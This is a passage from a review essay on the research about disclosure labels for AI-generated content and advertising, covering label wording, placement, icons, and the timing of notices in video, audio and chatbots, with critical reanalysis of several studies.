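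The advantages of this experiment over the others are its size and its use of real restaurant choices. But it measured behaviour, so it cannot show how many users knew that a listing was paid for. That may not matter much to a person looking for dinner, since a restaurant that pays for its listing can still serve a good meal. But someone who wants to know whether a photograph records a real event needs the label itself, whether or not it affects clicks. The result is a good reason not to assume that everyone who misses a label is harmed, but a weaker reason to think that labels can be small.

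### Labels that drop out of view

In the experiments on position, the label stayed fixed on the page, but on real platforms a post can have a label that never appears on the viewer's screen.

Social media apps, for example, often show only the first line or two of a long caption and hide the rest behind the word "more". If a creator writes "made with AI" after three sentences and a row of hashtags, only people who tap to open the caption can see the notice, however clear its wording. Moving the same words to the start would put them in front of everyone who looks at the caption.

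A similar problem arises when a platform puts its explanation in a menu behind a small icon or three dots, where people find it only if they already wonder how the picture was made. A menu is a reasonable place for details, such as which tool the creator used and for what, as long as the basic notice is visible without opening it.

Readers may also see a news article's headline and picture on the homepage, in search results or in a message from a friend before they open the article, if they open it at all. *Native advertising on news websites* (2024) found that popular American news sites labelled sponsored articles differently on the homepage and on the article's own page. Readers who see only the headline will miss a label that is only on the article page, and those who arrive through a shared link will miss one that is only on the homepage.

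Reposts and screenshots can remove the label. When a platform displays "AI Info" above a picture, the words are usually part of the app, not the picture, so they don't appear when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, or posts a screenshot cropped to the picture. Information stored in the file could let the next platform restore the label, but a screenshot creates a new file without that information.

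A notice written into a picture survives an ordinary repost, although someone can crop it out if it sits in a corner. It does not reach people who use screen readers, so a publisher who wants to include them also needs to put the notice in real text beside the picture. Text has no equivalent of a visible watermark. When someone copies part of an AI-written article into a message, a label above the headline stays on the original page, and the recipient will see a notice only if the copied passage contains one.

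## Which words and symbols people understand

People who find a label still have to work out what it means. Amazeen and Wojdynski's readers understood "paid advertisement" much better than "partner content". A larger British experiment has since compared eight labels on the same set of social media posts. The labels were for advertising, but the results show what kinds of wording people understand in a feed. They also show how easily the effect of a label's position can be mistaken for the effect of its wording.

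### Eight labels in an imitation feed

*Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025) reports an experiment on how well people recognise influencers' advertisements, which resemble their ordinary posts. The research company MTM ran it for the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates advertising in the UK. In July 2025, MTM showed 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 imitation TikTok and Instagram feeds that mixed influencer advertisements with brands' own advertisements, genuine reviews and ordinary posts. For each post, participants chose "definitely an ad", "maybe an ad" or "not an ad".

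The influencer advertisements were eight real posts, four from each platform. MTM made versions of each post that differed only in the label, including one with no label. Each participant saw four of the eight posts, each with a different label or none. Between 101 and 137 people saw each version.

| Label | Position | "Definitely an ad" | "Maybe an ad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | Start of the caption | 57% | 18% |
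| Paid Partnership | Platform's usual place | 57% | 17% |
| @brand | Within the caption | 56% | 19% |
| #ad | Within the caption | 55% | 16% |
| #thanks | Within the caption | 51% | 22% |
| #gifted | Within the caption | 48% | 22% |
| No label | – | 49% | 21% |
| Commission Paid (TikTok only) | Platform's usual place | 70% | 16% |
| Brand x Influencer (Instagram only) | Platform's usual place | 44% | 22% |

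The platforms supply "Paid Partnership" and "Commission Paid". "Brand x Influencer" marks a joint post by the company and the influencer, and "@brand" is a tag with the company's account name.

AD raised the share of viewers who were sure from 49 to 57 percent, so it informed about 16 percent (8 ÷ 51) of those who would not otherwise have been sure. If "maybe" also counts as recognition, the share rises from 70 to 75 percent, and AD informed a similar 17 percent of the remaining viewers. The definition matters more for #ad, which informed 12 percent by the strict count but only 3 percent by the loose one, so it apparently worked mainly by making suspicious viewers certain.

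Suspicion probably accounts for much of the 49 percent baseline, which is far higher than the 2 or 3 percent in Amazeen's studies. MTM asked about advertising at every post, and participants called genuine reviews "definitely an ad" 51 percent of the time, slightly more often than they said it of the unlabelled advertisements. Forty percent said it of a BBC News story. The comparison between reviews and advertisements is rough, because the products were different and a smaller share of participants answered for the reviews. Still, it gives little reason to think that people could tell a paid recommendation from a sincere one without a label.

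### Wording mixed with platform and position

On the same four TikTok posts, Commission Paid averaged 70 percent recognition and AD averaged 69 percent. Commission Paid leads AD by 13 points in the table largely because it appeared only on those posts, which were easier to recognise as advertisements. Without a label, the TikTok posts averaged about 62 percent, compared with about 38 percent for the four Instagram posts.

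The same correction helps Brand x Influencer, the label that seems to have done worst. It scored 44 percent, below the 49 percent for no label, but it appeared only on Instagram. On that platform it scored about six points higher than no label and close to AD, which averaged about 45 percent. A company that chose its labels by overall score would overrate one and wrongly reject the other.

AD came first in the caption and #ad came at a natural break further in, so the two-point difference between them could come from the position, the capital letters or chance. Both were visible without tapping "more", so the experiment can't show how much less effective AD would be if an influencer put it at the end of a long caption.

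The four labels that MTM placed within the caption offer the fairest comparison of wording. #ad scored 55 percent and #gifted 48 percent, and with more than 900 people seeing each label, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Both labels can be true of the same post, but viewers who see #gifted have to work out for themselves that a free product is a form of payment, and many evidently did not. "Partner content" probably failed for a similar reason, because unlike the nearly identical "Paid Partnership", it doesn't mention payment.

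The tag @brand did as well as #ad, although it does not mention advertising. It may have worked by confirming what the post already suggested, since its best result came on a post where a cook praised Boursin cheese and showed its logo to the camera. With the tag, 70 percent were sure the post was an advertisement, compared with 50 percent without a label. On a post of travel pictures featuring clothes from Gap, with no visible logo, the tag was among the weakest labels. An AI label that only names a tool, such as "Midjourney", would be similarly weak, because it would inform only people who know what the tool does.

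### The "ad clarity gap"

The Advertising Standards Authority uses the term "ad clarity gap" for the difference between posts that reveal their purpose and posts that don't. For example, the influencer said the brand's name aloud in three of the eight advertisements. Without a label, 61 percent of viewers were sure that these three were advertisements, compared with 43 percent for the other five, a gap that a good label should close.

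To measure this, the Authority divided each label's score on the less obvious posts by its score on the more obvious ones. AD scored 52 and 65 percent, so the Authority credited it with closing 80 percent of the gap. This figure is misleading because the same calculation gives 70 percent for posts that had no label to close the gap. The method also gives labels a lower figure for scoring well on the more obvious posts. #ad and @brand both scored 48 percent on the less obvious posts, where nobody said the brand's name, but the Authority credited #ad with closing 72 percent of the gap and @brand with only 67 percent, because @brand scored higher on the more obvious posts.

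A simpler measure is how much of the 18-point gap between the two sets of unlabelled posts a label removes. AD raised recognition of the less obvious posts from 43 to 52 percent, which is half the gap. Paid Partnership removed slightly more than half, and #ad a little over a quarter. #thanks removed none of it, and recognition was two points lower with #gifted than with no label, although that could be chance. These figures are still approximate, because the two sets of posts differed in other ways besides whether someone named the brand.

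Individual posts varied much more than the averages suggest. In one, an influencer held TRESemmé products and described their benefits in what participants called a "salesy" tone. Without a label, 82 percent of participants were sure that it was an advertisement, and none of the labels changed that share significantly. The Gap post had the lowest share without a label, at 29 percent. Putting "AD" at the start of its caption raised this only to 31 percent, while "Paid Partnership," placed where Instagram always puts it, raised it to 46 percent.

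Of the eight posts, the Gap post is probably the closest to an AI-made photograph, because viewers could not learn what they needed to know from the picture alone. Its result suggests that a standard label in a familiar place can reach people who do not read captions. But this is one post with about 120 viewers per version, so differences of up to about 12 points between two versions could easily be chance.

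The same problem affects the Authority's comparison of each post's best label with no label, which shows gains of 4 to 20 points. Picking the best of seven labels after seeing the results favours labels that scored well by chance. On a bodybuilder's post, the best label was #thanks, one point ahead of AD, although #thanks did only slightly better than no label overall.

### What people ask for

MTM also asked participants which labels they found clearest, without showing them a post. "Paid Partnership" was in the top three for 37 percent, the "ad" variants for 27 percent and "Commission Paid" for 25 percent. Only 17 percent put @brand in their top three, even though it had worked about as well as AD in the feed. Participants were judging how plainly a label states the facts, and their answers do not predict how many viewers will notice the label or draw the right conclusion from it.

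Older people were much less satisfied with the shortest labels. About a third of those under 45 put an "ad" variant in their top three, compared with 15 percent of those aged 45 to 64. In the older group, 18 percent found none of the labels clear. The Advertising Standards Authority suggests that older viewers want to know exactly how the influencer was rewarded, which the word "ad" does not show. Seventy percent of all participants wanted labels to be clearer about this.

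When people chose the three most effective places for a label, 56 percent included the picture or video itself and 53 percent included the very beginning of the caption. Forty percent chose a spoken mention, 32 percent a place among other hashtags and 28 percent the visible end of the caption. Only 15 percent chose the part of the caption that people must tap "more" to read. These are opinions too, and MTM did not test them by moving the same label around a post. But they are consistent with the eye-tracking study of an imitation Instagram feed, in which people looked at the picture far more often than at the profile name.

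Platform labels are also easier to find because they always look the same and appear in the same place. Influencers who write their own disclosures choose the words, size and position, so their followers have to search for the disclosure each time. AI labels could benefit from the same consistency.

### What "AI-generated" tells a reader

An AI authorship label has to show readers that AI was involved, and it may also have to show how much of the work AI did. It can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

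People seem to understand that AI was involved when a label includes the word "AI". *More Human or More AI?* cites research in which people consistently associated "AI-generated", "Generated with an AI tool" and "AI Manipulated" with AI involvement. YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label doesn't mention AI. A viewer could take "altered" to mean ordinary video editing, and "synthetic" is an unusual word for a film. Meta's "AI Info" mentions AI but does not state that AI made anything, so someone could take it for a button that offers an AI summary of the post. TikTok uses the plainer "AI-generated", with a separate version for posts whose creators applied the label themselves.

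*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or to a control group. Labels significantly increased people's belief that a social media post was AI-generated, a deepfake or edited by AI. People's trust in the label depended on its design. Readers can therefore understand a label but doubt its accuracy, and a platform that tests only understanding may miss this. The labels did not significantly change participants' willingness to like, comment on or share the posts.

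That experiment supports using a label, but it does not show which words best describe the extent of AI's role. A person who sees "AI-generated" on a retouched photograph may correctly conclude that AI was involved, but may also wrongly conclude that the event in the photograph never happened. Prajod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true. Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work.

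"AI-assisted" may suggest that a person was in charge and a machine helped, as when a journalist asks a language model to check spelling. But a publisher could also use it for an article that a model drafted and an editor skimmed. "Made with AI" fits both cases, so readers can't tell which one applies. That is enough for readers who only want to know whether AI was involved, but readers deciding whether a person checked the facts need a label that names the task, such as "AI translated this article" or "AI wrote this article and an editor checked it".

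Helberger and colleagues make a related distinction between labels that disclose how something was made and labels that warn of harm. "Manipulated" can be read either way, because to a photo editor it can describe any change to an image, while to many readers it implies an intention to deceive. A charity that used AI to blur children's faces would therefore have good reason to avoid the word. But on a fabricated video of a politician, a neutral phrase such as "made with AI" might leave out what viewers most need to know, that the politician never said those words.

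### Naming a chatbot

An AI identity disclosure mainly needs to tell the user whether a person or a machine is replying, but companies often choose words that leave this unclear. "Assistant" can mean either, since shops employ sales assistants and "virtual assistant" is a job title for people who do office work remotely. A chat window headed "Ava, your virtual assistant" could therefore be accurate whether Ava is a program or an employee.

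"Automated" is clearer but can describe how a message is sent rather than who wrote it. An out-of-office email is automated, even though a person wrote it. Someone who reads "automated account" on a social media profile may assume that a person writes the posts and software publishes them on a schedule. "Bot" more clearly rules out a human author. But people who know bots mainly as scripted menus or spam accounts may not expect one to discuss their marriage, and may decide after a few fluent replies that a person has taken over.

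These interpretations come from ordinary usage, so they are weaker evidence than the results for #gifted and "partner content". But they predict the same kind of failure, in which a term is accurate but leaves readers to infer the important part. "You are chatting with an AI, not a person" leaves much less to infer. A company could compare it with "virtual assistant" by showing each notice to a different group of customers and asking them after the chat who wrote the replies. Some of those customers should talk to human staff, because otherwise a group that assumes every reply comes from a bot would get a perfect score.

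### An icon with and without a word

Symbols could in principle avoid some of these problems of wording and translation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's labelling duties, includes an optional EU icon in three variants. The basic one shows only the letters "AI". The second adds "GENERATED", for content made entirely by AI without human editorial control, and the third adds "MODIFIED", for existing human work that someone has altered with AI (PPC Land, 2026).

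In an annex to the Code, the European Commission (2026) describes tests of several designs with users in several member states. The tests measured how authentic the content seemed, whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icon, and how much they trusted it. People noticed all the designs well, but designs with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Respondents said explicit text made the nature of the content less ambiguous. PPC Land reports that the Commission makes a broader claim in its guidance on the icons, that the basic icon performed better on every measure when a text label accompanied it.

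This is useful evidence that an icon should come with words, but it is hard to judge how much the words help. The annex gives no sample size, no scores and no result for people who saw the same content without an icon, so it is impossible to calculate the share of people the icon newly informed. The Commission has promised to publish the findings and methods.

People may have noticed the label more with "MODIFIED" added because the word is meaningful or because it made the label larger, and larger labels are easier to notice whatever they contain. A test could separate these explanations by comparing the word with a plain shape of the same size. The improvement in clarity is easier to attribute to the wording, because people couldn't learn what the AI had done from a larger "AI" alone.

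Despite these results, the Code makes only the two letters compulsory for companies that sign it, and encourages them to add "generated" or "modified". Copyright may be one reason. In an analysis cited by PPC Land, the law firm Bird & Bird points out that "generated" implies there may be no human author, and copyright does not protect work without one. If labels had to distinguish generated work from modified work, publishers could weaken their copyright claims by labelling accurately. Because the extra word is optional, companies have some incentive to choose "modified" or use neither word.

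The two words also do not cover every case. They don't fit an editor who rewrites half of an AI draft, because the icon describes AI modifying a human's work. An early draft of the Code had a separate scheme for distinguishing AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the European Commission announced in March 2026 that the second draft had removed it. That made the system simpler for publishers to apply, but it also removed a distinction that news readers might want.

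Language is another problem for a two-letter symbol. The Code calls for the English "AI" unless national language laws prevent it, but French, Spanish and Italian speakers usually write "IA", and German speakers "KI". Many of them will know the English letters from product names, but others, particularly older people, may not. The annex does not give results by country or age. The British finding that far fewer people aged 45 to 64 thought "ad" was among the clearest labels is a reason to test the basic icon separately on that age group.

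Helberger and colleagues similarly conclude from their review of research on AI labels that icons and short warnings may attract attention but often do not give people enough information to interpret what they see. The practical advantage of an icon is that people can learn to find it quickly once it is common. Until then, people rely mostly on a word beside the icon to understand what it means.

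### One line or a paragraph

Publishers could write longer disclosures for readers who want to know what AI did. Prajod and colleagues tested this with 40 students, researchers and other staff at a research institute in Amsterdam. Each participant read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had produced by either lightly editing real articles or writing new ones based on them. The first four had no disclosure. The other eight had one at the top, which was one line long for half the participants and a full paragraph for the rest.

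The one-line notice for edited articles said that an AI tool had been used "to add an extra layer to the editing process". The paragraph-length notice listed the tasks the tool had helped with, including structure, language and suggestions for checking facts. It also said that a journalist had reviewed and approved everything, and gave an address for reporting errors.

Six participants missed the disclosure in at least one session. Three had the one-line version and three had the paragraph, so extra length did not obviously make the notice harder to miss, though the numbers are too small to rule out a difference. More importantly, 15 percent missed a notice at the top of a short article in a quiet room, with an instruction to read it, and people reading the news at home have none of those advantages.

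Among the 30 remaining participants with usable recordings, those shown one-line notices spent about 19 percent longer looking at the disclosure and article than those shown paragraphs, and made about 18 percent more eye movements. The difference was clearest for articles that AI had only edited. However, participants rated the effort of reading at about 9 out of 30 with either notice or none, and their pupil size, another sign of mental effort, hardly changed.

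Prajod and colleagues suggest that readers who see a short notice search the article for signs of AI because they learn that AI was involved but not what it did. Several participants said in interviews that the one-line notices were vague. One doubted that their mother would understand what it meant for AI to be a final layer.

The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Lifestyle articles were the only ones that people clearly viewed for longer with a one-line notice than with no notice. Most of the other significant differences were between the one-line notice and the paragraph, partly because people spent less time on articles with the paragraph than on articles with no disclosure. The paragraph for edited articles added more than 60 words to an article of 250 to 300, so anyone who read both in full should have taken longer. People may have skimmed the notice, the article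 or both. They had also practised on four articles by then, because the session without disclosures always came first.

The comparison of a one-line disclosure with a paragraph also used two groups of about 15 people, so a few slow readers in one group could account for much of the difference. Neither group had seen a disclosure in the first session, so that session could have shown whether the groups already differed, but the paper gives only their combined average. The result justifies a larger experiment but is weak evidence for telling publishers to prefer paragraphs.

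The study also did not test whether a short notice has to be vague. The phrase "an extra layer to the editing process" would puzzle most people in a notice of any length. "AI corrected the grammar in this article" is short and leaves readers with far fewer questions. If the information-gap explanation is right, a specific notice like this should prevent the extra searching without people having to read a paragraph.

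Of the 34 participants whose answers the researchers analysed, 22 preferred the detailed version. But six participants said that detailed notices were too long and that readers would probably skip them, as they do cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that opens to show more. This would keep the basic disclosure visible and let curious readers find the rest, as long as the short part makes sense on its own. The participants also knew a good deal about AI, scoring themselves 26 out of 30 on average, so the general public may need plainer wording.

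More detail can also mislead if the format emphasises the wrong thing. *More Human or More AI?* tested four ways of explaining how journalists and AI had shared the work on an article with 32 readers in a laboratory: a text, two timelines and a chatbot that answered questions from a menu. The text explained this least effectively, and the chatbot gave the most in-depth information. Both timelines gave a clearer overview of the editorial steps, but the one organised by role made AI's contribution seem larger in articles that people had mostly written, and the one organised by task made people seem more involved in articles that were mostly AI's work.

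## When to disclose in video and audio

Publishers have to choose when a disclosure appears in a video as well as where. A label on a web page stays in place, so a reader who misses it can scroll back. If a notice appears in a video for three seconds, viewers who were looking at something else, or who had not yet started watching, have no reason to rewind and look for it. The notice can come before the content, in the opening seconds, partway through or at the end, or it can stay on the screen throughout.

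Every option except the last misses some people. Those who join a live broadcast late, or open a clip cut from the middle, never see an opening notice, and those who leave early never see a closing one. Repeating the notice can still miss most people. If a broadcast shows it briefly every ten minutes, and people arrive at random moments and stay for three minutes, only about 30 percent of them will be watching when it appears. The EU's AI Act requires the notice by a person's first exposure, which for a latecomer may be the middle of the broadcast.

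Regulators faced this problem earlier with product placement on television, in which a company pays for its brand to appear inside a programme. *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, 2015) describes how European and American rules differed. European broadcasters had to identify such programmes at the start, at the end and after every advertising break. American broadcasters had to make only one announcement, at the beginning or the end, and could put it in closing credits that were often unreadable.

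### Before, during or after

The European rules led the same three researchers to test whether timing matters. In *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content* (2014), they found that a notice before or during the sponsored part of a television programme helped viewers recognise it as advertising. Those viewers then watched more critically and thought less of the brand. A notice at the end of the programme had none of these effects. The researchers reasoned that an early notice prepares viewers for what is coming and gives them time to think about it.

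Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh seem to have found the opposite in *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (2013). In one of their three experiments, people watched a sitcom in which a breakfast cereal appeared for a few seconds, and later listed the first cereals that came to mind. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Covert product placements in TV shows increase consumers' memories and brand attitudes* (2013) reports that people who saw a real brand were more than three times as likely to list it in their top three as people who saw a fictitious one, and also liked it more. A disclosure before the show removed the effect on the lists but not on liking, while a disclosure after the show removed both effects.

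The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Campbell and her colleagues tested whether people corrected for an influence, which is easier just after someone has pointed it out. According to Boerman and colleagues, Campbell's team explained the shorter lists by saying that viewers left the brand off on purpose. The cereal experiment therefore shows that a late notice can change people's answers, but it doesn't show how many people would notice it at home. Its participants were still there when the show ended, but someone who closes a fabricated video after 20 seconds will not see a correction in the credits.

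*How audience and disclosure characteristics influence memory of sponsorship disclosures* (2015) found that viewers remembered a notice in the middle or at the end of a programme better than one at the beginning. This may be partly because less time passed between a later notice and the questions about it. Viewers who were more involved in the programme remembered the notice less well, so a gripping video may need a stronger notice.

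These findings resemble those for web pages, where few people looked at a label above the headline, although it was the only label that could inform them before they started reading. An opening notice in a video can also inform people before the content begins, but it is similarly easy to miss. One way to make it more noticeable is to show it alone, before anything else appears on the screen.

In *Effects of disclosing influencer marketing in videos*, Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) showed 272 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 a video of just over six minutes in which popular YouTubers took on a challenge for the soft drink Fanta or the frozen food brand Iglo. Some children first saw a black screen for ten seconds with a sentence saying that the brand had paid the influencer. Others saw the same sentence for ten seconds over the opening of the video, and the rest saw no notice.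 Measured with an eye tracker, children looked at the sentence for an average of 5.3 seconds when it came before the video and 2.2 seconds when it appeared over the opening.

The extra looking improved children's understanding very little. Those who looked longer were more likely to pick the right sentence from a list afterwards, and those who picked it were more aware of the sponsorship. But the researchers found no direct effect of timing on awareness. In the simple correlations, children who had no notice were slightly less aware that the video was sponsored, and the two kinds of notice barely differed. Both challenges involved the brand or its products, so many children could probably work out who was paying without a notice. A notice might help more on an AI-made video that gives no such hints. However, ten seconds of black screen is a long wait before a 15-second clip.

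### How long, and in what form

In *Sponsorship disclosure* (2012), Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens tested how long a notice should last. The 116 participants watched television with a three-second notice, a six-second notice or none. Both notices made people more likely to remember the brand, but mainly the six-second one led them to recognise the advertising and then distrust it. A three-second notice may draw people's attention to a brand without making clear why it is there.

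The later study of memory offers weaker support for longer notices. Duration alone did not affect whether people remembered the notice, though they remembered it best when it stayed on screen longer and they already knew the programme. Six seconds is therefore a reasonable minimum for a short sentence on television, but not a proven threshold.

The 2015 eye-tracking study kept the notice on screen for six seconds and varied its form. The researchers showed 178 students at a Dutch university a shortened episode of a police series in which the detectives drink Nescafé. Shortly after the opening titles, most of them saw a notice in the top right corner. It was a small "PP" logo, the sentence "This program contains product placement", or both.

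Only 8 percent of viewers looked at the logo, compared with 88 percent for the sentence and 94 percent for the combination. Viewers then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the episode contained advertising. The average was 4.2 with either no notice or the logo, 5.5 with the sentence, and 5.0 with the combination.

Boerman and colleagues concluded that combining the sentence and the logo worked best, because people looked at the combination most and those who looked more were more likely to recognise the advertising. Their averages make this doubtful, since the sentence scored higher without the logo. The only difference in recognition too large to attribute to chance was between the sentence and the logo. Only 29 people saw no notice, too few to show how much better the sentence was than no notice. The experiment is good evidence for using words but much weaker evidence for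 adding a symbol. The sentence was also larger than the logo, which may explain some of the difference in looking. The European Commission's tests of its AI icon also favoured versions with a clear word.

### AI labels on video advertisements

The advertising research company MediaScience has since compared AI labels directly. In its 2026 test, 900 Americans watched video ads with one of four labels or no label, then said whether they thought AI had generated the ads. The trade publication Marketing Dive reports the results, which can be used to calculate the share of viewers who learned from a label that AI had generated the ads.

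| Label | Viewers who recognised the ad as AI-generated | Share newly informed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | – |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 3% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 6% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 16% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 20% |

The best label raised recognition by 13 percentage points, so it informed about 20 percent (13 ÷ 64) of the viewers who would not otherwise have known. About half of viewers still did not realise the advertisement was AI-generated, although the label was on screen throughout.

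The two short text labels were shown for the same length of time, so the difference between them comes from timing or chance. Viewers may be more willing to read small text before they are absorbed in the advertisement's story. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that people forget notices at the start of television programmes, because viewers are questioned much sooner after the start of an advertisement than after the start of a programme.

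If the five groups were the same size, each had about 180 people, and a difference of less than about ten points between two groups could easily be chance. Continuous text clearly beat no label and narrowly beat the icon. The six-point advantage of early text over delayed text and the three-point advantage of continuous text over text in the first three seconds are less certain. For a short advertisement that everyone watches from the beginning, text in the first three seconds may give most of the benefit. Continuous text also reaches people who look up halfway through, whom a test like this would not include.

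The icon worked worst, yet 42% of viewers chose it as their favourite label, 13 points ahead of any other option. MediaScience's chief executive, Duane Varan, suggested that teaching people what the icon means would probably help, but said that for now "you really need those texts". British viewers' opinions of influencer labels were a similarly poor guide to which ones worked.

MediaScience presented the study mainly as good news for advertisers, because none of the labels significantly harmed the advertisement's performance. Between 54 and 61 percent of viewers in each group recalled the brand without help. Of the viewers who saw a text label, 69 or 70 percent liked the advertisement, compared with 63 percent of those who saw no label and 56 percent of those who saw the icon.

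MediaScience has a commercial interest in this conclusion. In October 2025, it launched MediaPET.ai, a platform that makes video advertisements with AI (MediaScience, 2025). The platform and the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute at Adelaide University were partners in the study. The company has a less obvious reason to want one label to inform more people than another, so the comparison of labels is probably more trustworthy than the reassurance to advertisers.

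The reassurance is also limited because the labels informed few people. Even with continuous text, only 13 of every 100 viewers learned something they would not otherwise have known. If learning about the AI had lowered those viewers' liking by 20 points, the group's average would have fallen by only 2.6 points, far too little for a study of this size to detect. A label that reached everyone might affect advertising more.

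TV Technology's *Study*, an article about the research, mistakenly presents the figures 36, 38, 40, 46 and 49 as scores for "ad memory". They must be for awareness of AI, because the same article reports that early text raised awareness by 28 percent and continuous text by 36 percent, which are the increases from 36 to 46 and from 36 to 49. These relative increases also make the labels sound more effective than they were, since a 36 percent rise here means 13 more viewers in every hundred.

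Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of labels in three laboratory experiments, reported in *The Cost of Transparency*. People saw image and video advertisements with the label "human made", "AI assisted" or "AI generated" shown before, during or after the advertisement. They looked at the labels early and gave less attention to the persuasive parts of the advertisement. Wording that implied more automation made the advertisement seem less authentic, and showing the label beforehand strengthened these effects.

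This supports the view that people give more weight to a notice when it comes first. But the experiments measured gaze, facial expressions, skin responses and attitudes, so they do not show which timing made the most people aware that AI was involved. Each participant also saw several versions, and people who have already seen a few labels are likely to look for the next one.

### Disclaimers on political advertisements

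Notices are harder to keep short in political advertising, because American states often prescribe a whole sentence. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested two such sentences in 2024. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, 1,000 people watched advertisements for fictional candidates, some with a disclaimer and some without.

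One disclaimer, which followed Michigan's law, said that the video had been "manipulated by technical means" and showed speech or conduct that did not occur. The other, which followed Florida's law, said that the video was made wholly or partly by generative AI. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, either disclaimer takes at least four seconds to read, longer than MediaScience's short labels stayed on screen.

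In the group of New York University participants with the worst recall, 37 percent did not recall any words about AI afterwards. The true share who missed the disclaimer could be higher, since 29.5 percent of the control group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment remembered a notice they never saw. If false memories were as common in the New York University group, slightly less than half of its members really remembered the disclaimer.

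The wording could also have made recall look worse than it was. Michigan's disclaimer doesn't mention AI, so a viewer who read all of it could truthfully say they saw nothing about AI and still know the most important fact, that the events in the video did not happen. Florida's disclaimer does mention AI, but it covers everything from an invented speech to a computer-generated sky. Participants preferred a broad disclaimer for any use of AI, although more states had chosen Michigan's approach.

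People who saw an AI disclaimer on a political ad rated the candidate who made the ad as less trustworthy and less appealing. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* quotes Scott Babwah Brennen, one of the study's four authors, as saying that viewers rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy than the attacker. The researchers called this a "backfire effect".

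It is unclear how much of this reaction was to AI and how much to the warning. A later study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members make such ads, found that an AI disclaimer increased mistrust even when the ad contained nothing AI-generated. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* presents the result as a problem with disclosure laws. The consultants have an interest in that conclusion, but the result also suggests that viewers noticed the disclaimer and believed it. The question affects more campaigns every year as states pass new laws. Engadget counted 20 states with disclosure rules in 2024, and by June 2026 more than 30 had passed some kind of law on AI in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

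### Notices that people hear

Written notices in a video compete for attention with everything else on the screen, and people who are only listening miss them. A spoken notice avoids both problems. Pfeuffer (2018), in *The Effects and Underlying Mechanisms of Sponsorship Disclosure in eWOM*, tested both kinds on 462 American adults, who watched an actress review a product in the style of a YouTube video. In some versions she thanked the brand aloud for sponsoring the review. In others the same words appeared on the screen while she introduced the product, and some versions had both. The notice lasted about seven seconds each time.

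When Pfeuffer asked whether the video had disclosed any sponsorship, 39 percent of those given the written notice said yes, compared with 65 percent for the spoken notice and 70 percent for both. In the control group, which had no notice, 20 percent either reported one or could not remember. If all of them had reported one, correcting for guessing would reduce the three figures to about 23, 56 and 63 percent, and the figure for the spoken notice would still be more than twice that for the written one.

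The five-point advantage of using both spoken and written disclosures could be chance, but using both still helps reach more people. Blind viewers and people who have looked away can hear the spoken disclosure, and deaf viewers and people watching with the sound off can read the written one.

The notice made less difference to what people thought of the review. When Pfeuffer asked people who had been given a notice what they remembered, between 2 and 6 percent mentioned the sponsorship. Participants thought the review was trying fairly hard to persuade them, and their ratings did not depend on whether the notice was written or spoken. Perhaps they already expected YouTube reviews to sell things. An earlier review of 21 studies, *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, also concluded that a disclosure's modality had no significant effect, but that its timing and duration did. Pfeuffer's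 experiment is therefore a reason to prefer speech for getting a notice across, but it does not show that people draw different conclusions from a notice they hear.

A sound without words seems much less useful. Mandolfo, Di Dalmazi and Lamberti (2022), in *Now you see me*, had 60 people watch music videos with a car brand placed in them. A written notice appeared on a black screen for six seconds before each one, and half the participants also heard the brand's melody with it. People remembered the notice 93 percent of the time but the melody only 30 percent. Naming the brand and showing its logo helped them recognise the advertising, but playing the melody did not.

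A brand melody is meant to bring a company to mind, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a tone that means "AI". A new tone would also be at a disadvantage because nobody would know at first what it meant, and many callers already take a beep to mean that someone is recording the call. As with an icon, people would have to learn the tone's meaning from accompanying words.

People often listen to podcasts with the phone in a pocket, so they won't see a label in the episode's description while they listen. They can skip a spoken notice at the start of the episode, and it may come half an hour before an advertisement in an AI voice. If the results from television carry over, the best time to disclose is immediately before the AI voice begins or in its first sentence. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually take a cloned voice and the real speaker for the same person, so disclosure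 is most needed when an advertiser clones the host. Yet only 45 percent of the people in MediaScience's survey thought that AI voices needed disclosure, compared with 60 percent for simulated humans.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure can work in sound alone. According to Boerman and colleagues, disclosure lowered listeners' opinion of the brand in *An Examination of the Effects of Activating Persuasion Knowledge on Consumer Response* (2008), a study of brands embedded in radio shows. Listeners must have heard and understood the disclosure for that to happen. But an experiment with undistracted participants cannot show how many people would notice a disclosure in a podcast while driving or cooking.

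The natural time for a notice on a phone call is during the greeting, before the caller has said anything private. But callers are least likely to be listening closely then, because they may be expecting a recorded menu or still thinking about how to explain their problem. About a third of Pfeuffer's participants did not report the spoken notice, even though they had been told to watch carefully and had nothing else to do. That share may be higher or lower on calls than in videos, since a caller has to follow what the other party says in order to reply.

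A company could make the notice harder to miss by having the agent say "I'm an AI system, not a person" and then ask whether the caller wants to continue. The caller would have to answer, which video viewers never have to do. Some people would still say yes out of habit, without taking in what they had agreed to.

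## Repetition in conversations: opening notices, permanent badges and reminders

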